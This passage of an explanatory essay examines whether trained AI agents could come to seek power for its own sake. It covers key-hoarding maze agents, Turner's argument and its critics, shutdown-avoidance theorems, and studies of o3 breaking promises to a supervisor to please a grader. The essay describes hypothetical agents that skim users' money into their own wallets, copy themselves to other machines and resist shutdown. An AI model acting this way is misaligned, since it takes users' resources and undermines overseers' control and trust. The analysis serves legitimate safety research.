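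*Searching for Goals* reports more ambiguous results from Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters. Simple classifiers could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but no better than classifiers that saw only its observations. The researchers then retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original as good at the task as the retrained copy. The paper suggests that this may amount to strengthening a shard, but the retraining could also have built a new habit, and the paper calls the evidence inconclusive.

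Shard theory has drawn several objections:

- **Scope.** Turner later limited the essay on reward to methods that directly adjust a policy without learning a model of the world, such as PPO. Critics say this leaves out humans, language models and systems such as AlphaZero, which plans its moves in board games. The objection doesn't affect the agents that hoarded keys, which learned with PPO.
- **Psychology.** ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. It neglects top-down influences on learning, though, which may make human values less tied to particular situations. A small network that reacts to one image at a time is an easier case for the theory.
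- **Precision.** One reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons can move from one shard to another. The theory has no mathematical definition that would answer this, so it is hard to say what behavior would count against it.

### A fixed routine

After Langosco and colleagues published their results, a commenter suggested that the agent might be following the rule "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". The agent needs no memory to follow this rule. Each image shows which keys are left, so it can go to the nearest key if any remain and otherwise to the nearest chest.

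A rule like this also explains why the agent sometimes tried to reach the icons of the keys it was already carrying, which a planner that understood the game would not do. If the rule responds to anything that looks like a key, the icons will keep triggering it for as long as the agent holds keys.

The agent also opened some chests before it had all the keys, which seems to count against a strict routine. But an agent with a key opens any chest it walks over, so some of those chests may have been on the way to the next key. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the agent left its path to open a chest.

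A master's student at the University of Cape Town found similar behavior in the original *Heist* game. In that game, the agent may need a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The student trained a small network on the game, then put it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and with one key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

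The agent may value blue keys, but a learned order explains the result just as well, because the blue key came first in every training level that had keys. Experiments on the network's activations provide some evidence for a learned order. Certain activations rose as the agent collected each object. Adding the same amount to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first up to 94% of the time, as if it had already taken the blue one. But subtracting made it go for the red key up to 52% of the time, which a learned order doesn't predict.

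Adding a second blue key could separate the two explanations. After taking one blue key, an agent that follows the order should go to the green key, while an agent drawn to blue keys should go to the other blue one.

### A level with keys and no chests

Suppose we put the agent that hoarded keys in a maze with many keys and no chests. If "its goal is to collect keys" only describes its past behavior, the natural prediction is that it will collect them again, and we would change the description if it didn't. The other readings predict the following.

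| What the network has learned | While keys remain | After the last key |
|---|---|---|
| To search for ways to get keys | Takes an efficient route through all of them | Has nothing left to seek |
| To search for ways to open chests | Has no reason to prefer any move | Has no reason to prefer any move |
| A key shard and a chest shard | Goes for keys, with no chests to compete | Drifts, or heads for the key icons |
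| "All keys, then all chests" | Collects every key | Stalls, or heads for the key icons |

Collecting the keys would be only weak evidence that the agent isn't searching for chests. No behavior earns any reward in this maze, so an agent that cared only about chests would lose nothing by picking up keys. Shard theory's prediction is also uncertain, because every training maze contained chests and the theory doesn't specify whether the key shard would be as active without them.

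The agent's route would be more informative. A corridor might have one key 4 steps to the agent's left and two more 3 and 9 steps to its right. An agent that always goes to the nearest key would take the two on the right first and need 22 steps to collect all three. A planner would start with the key on the left and finish in 17.

Telling shards from a strict routine requires putting a chest back. If the agent is holding a key, the nearest chest is one step away and the nearest remaining key is twenty steps away in the other direction, an agent following the routine will go to the key. An agent with two shards should sometimes go to the chest instead.

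## Could AI agents come to seek power for its own sake in this way?

Keys are useful only in a maze with chests, but money, computing power and access to other people's systems help with almost any job. An AI agent trained on many real jobs would therefore get plenty of practice at acquiring them. In November 2024 Alexander Turner argued that this practice could lead to intrinsic power-seeking, in which the agent seeks power for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

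Turner's argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to finish tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This will reinforce whatever behavior finishes tasks reliably, and the behavior will generalize.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will finish those tasks by gaining it.
5. Training will therefore reinforce the AI's power-seeking actions again and again.
6. There is a "decent chance" that the reinforced circuits favor gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

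Turner concludes that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can. Another version of the argument uses the stronger word "likely" in both places. In shard theory, the circuits in premise 6 are the small parts that make up a shard.

In Turner's hypothetical example, an agent with a weak tendency of this kind reserves a bit more computing power than it needs "just in case", and skims some of the money it earns for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. An agent with a strong tendency copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original, and writes in its reasoning that the copy will help it serve the user. Neither agent needs a long-term scheme. The second might even care about people and believe it is doing what they want.

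Turner compares this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Human raters approve of flattering answers on many different tasks, so training reinforces flattery. The reward in that case is faulty because it directly favors flattery, whereas in Turner's scenario the reward could be entirely correct, as it was in the keys game.

### From "reinforced" to "for its own sake"

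Premise 5 is fairly easy to accept, because training can spread a trait that is not itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy. Some actions had a trait that did not affect the reward, which depended only on the action's quality. The trait became more common in training when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with.

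*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behavior spreads under a training method called GRPO. The method has a model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. An attempt that earns more than the group's average has a positive advantage. If a behavior appears in a share p of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage A, each batch of training changes the behavior's weight (on a logarithmic scale) by

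Δθ = k × p × A

where k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With an average advantage of 0.4, a behavior that appears in half of all attempts gains 0.2k per batch, and one that appears in 1% of attempts gains 0.004k. Ways of gaining power that a model already uses often would therefore spread fastest.

The formula also suggests why wasteful power-seeking might survive training. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each finished job and loses 0.01 for reserving a second server, and 90% of jobs can't be finished without one. An agent that always reserves the server averages 0.99 per job, while an agent that first checks whether it needs one averages 0.991. Training therefore only weakly favors the second agent. If the agent reserves the server in every attempt at a job, training doesn't favor checking at all, because GRPO compares the attempts only with one another, so the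 average advantage of reserving is zero.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) made much the same point before Turner did. They observe that many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, so training could consistently reinforce resource acquisition as a goal. They add that resource acquisition needn't correlate perfectly with reward, since a policy could learn the goal along with a few narrow exceptions. More varied training would remove many such correlations but perhaps not all of them.

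Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that represents outcomes internally and plans to bring some of them about, whereas Turner's circuits need not plan anything. Ngo and colleagues' definition of a goal doesn't explicitly separate terminal goals from instrumental ones, but they say that on a strict reading only terminal goals would qualify, because the policy would have to pursue the goal even when doing so isn't useful.

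So training could plausibly leave an agent with a habit of reserving too many servers, but premise 6 requires a general attraction to power. Servers, money and passwords have little in common on the surface, and an agent might learn a separate habit for each. It could learn a general attraction to power only if its network represented what they share. Ngo and colleagues expect capable models to form goals in terms of such high-level concepts, and point out that InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. That makes a general attraction to power more plausible, but the trainers wanted InstructGPT to follow instructions, whereas an attraction to power would have to emerge as a by-product of training.

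Premise 6 also conflates whether the agent wants power for any further purpose with whom the power is for. An agent that reserves too many servers for its user's project may have no further purpose in mind, but the servers are still the user's. The Bitcoin wallet, however, serves only the AI. To fill it, the agent would have to carry over a habit it learned with accounts that serve the job. The first five premises don't explain why it would do that. It might if training included long tasks, such as running a business, in which the agent did better by building up reserves of its own.

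Turner points out that trainers can't distinguish the good motive from the bad one with the usual forms of feedback. Whether they score the result or check how the AI got there, they see the same power-seeking actions with either motive and reinforce them. This is a reason to doubt that training would correct a bad motive, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

### Power as a means to other goals

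The better-known argument that AI would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means would be useful for many different terminal goals. For example, an agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

Turner and four colleagues turned this idea into theorems in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified account of them. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there on average, given uncertainty about the reward function R:

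Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward any policy can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states, where it can stay in one state or move freely between them. We assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three states in random order. The power of shutdown is 2.5, the average reward. The power of any state in the room is 3.75, because the best reward in the room is 4 in three-quarters of the orders and 3 in the rest. Unless the agent discounts the future heavily, entering the room is the better choice in 18 of the 24 possible orders.

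The theorems generalize this counting argument. Suppose the first of two states offers at least the options of the second, up to relabeling. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A similar result holds for choosing the action that keeps more options open. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the approach to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

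In these theorems, an agent gains power because power helps it get something else, and a rational agent would stop once power no longer helped. Turner later argued that some agents would keep seeking power past that point, like the agent that collected more keys than it needed.

The two kinds of power-seeking will often be hard to tell apart. Ngo and colleagues say it is no coincidence that acquiring resources is both a goal training might reinforce and a convergent instrumental goal. Whatever helped with many training tasks will probably help with many later ones, for roughly the same reasons.

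### Which doubts about instrumental convergence carry over?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but proves that it can't always predict what an agent will choose. The proof compares two options. With ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. If an outcome the agent likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the expected values are:

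| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome but one | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Likes only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, while the one that is hard to please prefers the second. We can't say which a typical agent would choose without knowing something about how agents get their goals. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any goal would make such power attractive.

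This doesn't refute Turner's argument, because Turner starts from how agents get their goals. Tarsney also suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should consider aversion to power as likely as attraction to it. Premise 5 is a reason to expect attraction. But developers also train models not to misbehave, which could teach them an aversion to power, and Turner's premises don't establish which effect is stronger.

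One of Thorstad's three objections to the 2021 theorems is that avoiding shutdown, or keeping options open, falls far short of disempowering humanity. Another is that designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it, even if the agent does nothing there but count sheep. So either designers have an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would want.

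Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. Upbringing and moral learning make a person likely to prefer helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, so someone with this preference doesn't have it merely by luck. Thorstad says the 2021 model leaves out the corresponding facts about an AI's training.

The second and third objections don't affect Turner's argument, because it doesn't count states or reward functions. If anything, it is the kind of argument the third objection calls for, one about what training makes likely. The first objection still applies. Most people like money but wouldn't rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too, and Thorstad argues that even agents that pursue power may not pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Turner doesn't specify how strong the desire for power would be, and describes the weak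 version as annoying and wasteful but not dangerous.

Even a weak preference for power could matter in the wrong setting. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a small reward for the means was enough to make a strong optimizer stay with the means forever. An agent can also accumulate money and computing power for much longer than it can collect keys, which run out.

Thorstad also doubts that the keys result carries over to language models. A simple agent may come to pursue keys for their own sake, but a system trained on text about nearly every subject is less likely to. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so when Thorstad suggested the strategy.

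Broad knowledge probably helps, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key it didn't need. Ngo and colleagues point out more generally that understanding its designers' goals doesn't cause a model to adopt them, since training selects goals for their effect on reward and for how easily the network learns them.

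### Two predictions and an objection

Turner made two predictions about AI systems built within three years, or by late 2027. The first is that agentic systems will be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, just as today's chatbots are easier to make sycophantic than not. The second is that these systems will seek power in situations unlike those in training, but in ways that don't seem part of a larger plan for power. Turner admits the predictions are imprecise.

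The writer Gwern objected that both already seemed true, and that we should expect both from any flexible, intelligent agent. An agent that handles many kinds of tasks for many kinds of people should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power, even if it can't say what they are for. Like insurance, these precautions usually turn out to be unnecessary but are sometimes useful. Gwern also thinks it doesn't matter if some small part of the agent "intrinsically" wants power, since muscles contract in response to signals without any understanding of why, and the movement still serves a purpose.

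Another reader paraphrased Turner's reply, which was that Gwern had the point backwards. Turner said the agent as a whole has the intrinsic desire, while the subshards are only pieces of the algorithm and don't want anything. The subshards seek power directly, not as part of a broader plan. Gwern didn't understand the reply. A third commenter still thought the behavior sounded instrumental, but suggested that an agent might seek too much power simply because seeking power had worked so often before.

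That suggestion is close to what Turner means, but it also shows how the two views differ. Insurance makes sense only if the agent might need it. An agent that buys spare computing power as insurance should stop when the price gets too high, or when it knows the job is finished and the computers will be switched off. An agent with the habit Turner describes might keep buying anyway. Gwern is right that the predictions don't capture this difference, since a prudent agent could satisfy both of them.

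Existing evidence about power-seeking has the same limitation. Ngo and colleagues cite two studies. In one, language models fine-tuned to maximize their score in text-based social games took the most power-seeking actions. In the other, larger models and models with more reinforcement learning expressed a greater desire for resources. Both findings fit Turner's argument, but they would also fit agents that sought power as a way to win.

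### Evidence from reward-seeking

More recently, researchers have studied whether reinforcement learning leads models to adopt a different general strategy, working out which answers will score well with the grader, the automated process that scores them. Like power-seeking, this strategy is useful across many tasks.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

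| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the trend varied by test.

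The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, that found no such effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favors reward-seeking, and presents the hypothesis that more diverse training makes it more likely to emerge. In the model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

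Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking, and van der Weij and colleagues study how traits spread in general, but neither team tests whether a model values power for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between a model that wants the grader's approval as an end and one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid modification or gain influence later.

The analogy between reward and power is weakest in how varied training affects each. A model that correctly works out what the grader rewards loses no reward on any task, so adding more tasks gives training nothing to correct. But an agent that hoards servers loses reward on tasks where the extra servers use up resources without helping. More varied training could therefore encourage reward-seeking while discouraging the hoarding of power, if it includes enough tasks where gaining power wastes resources.
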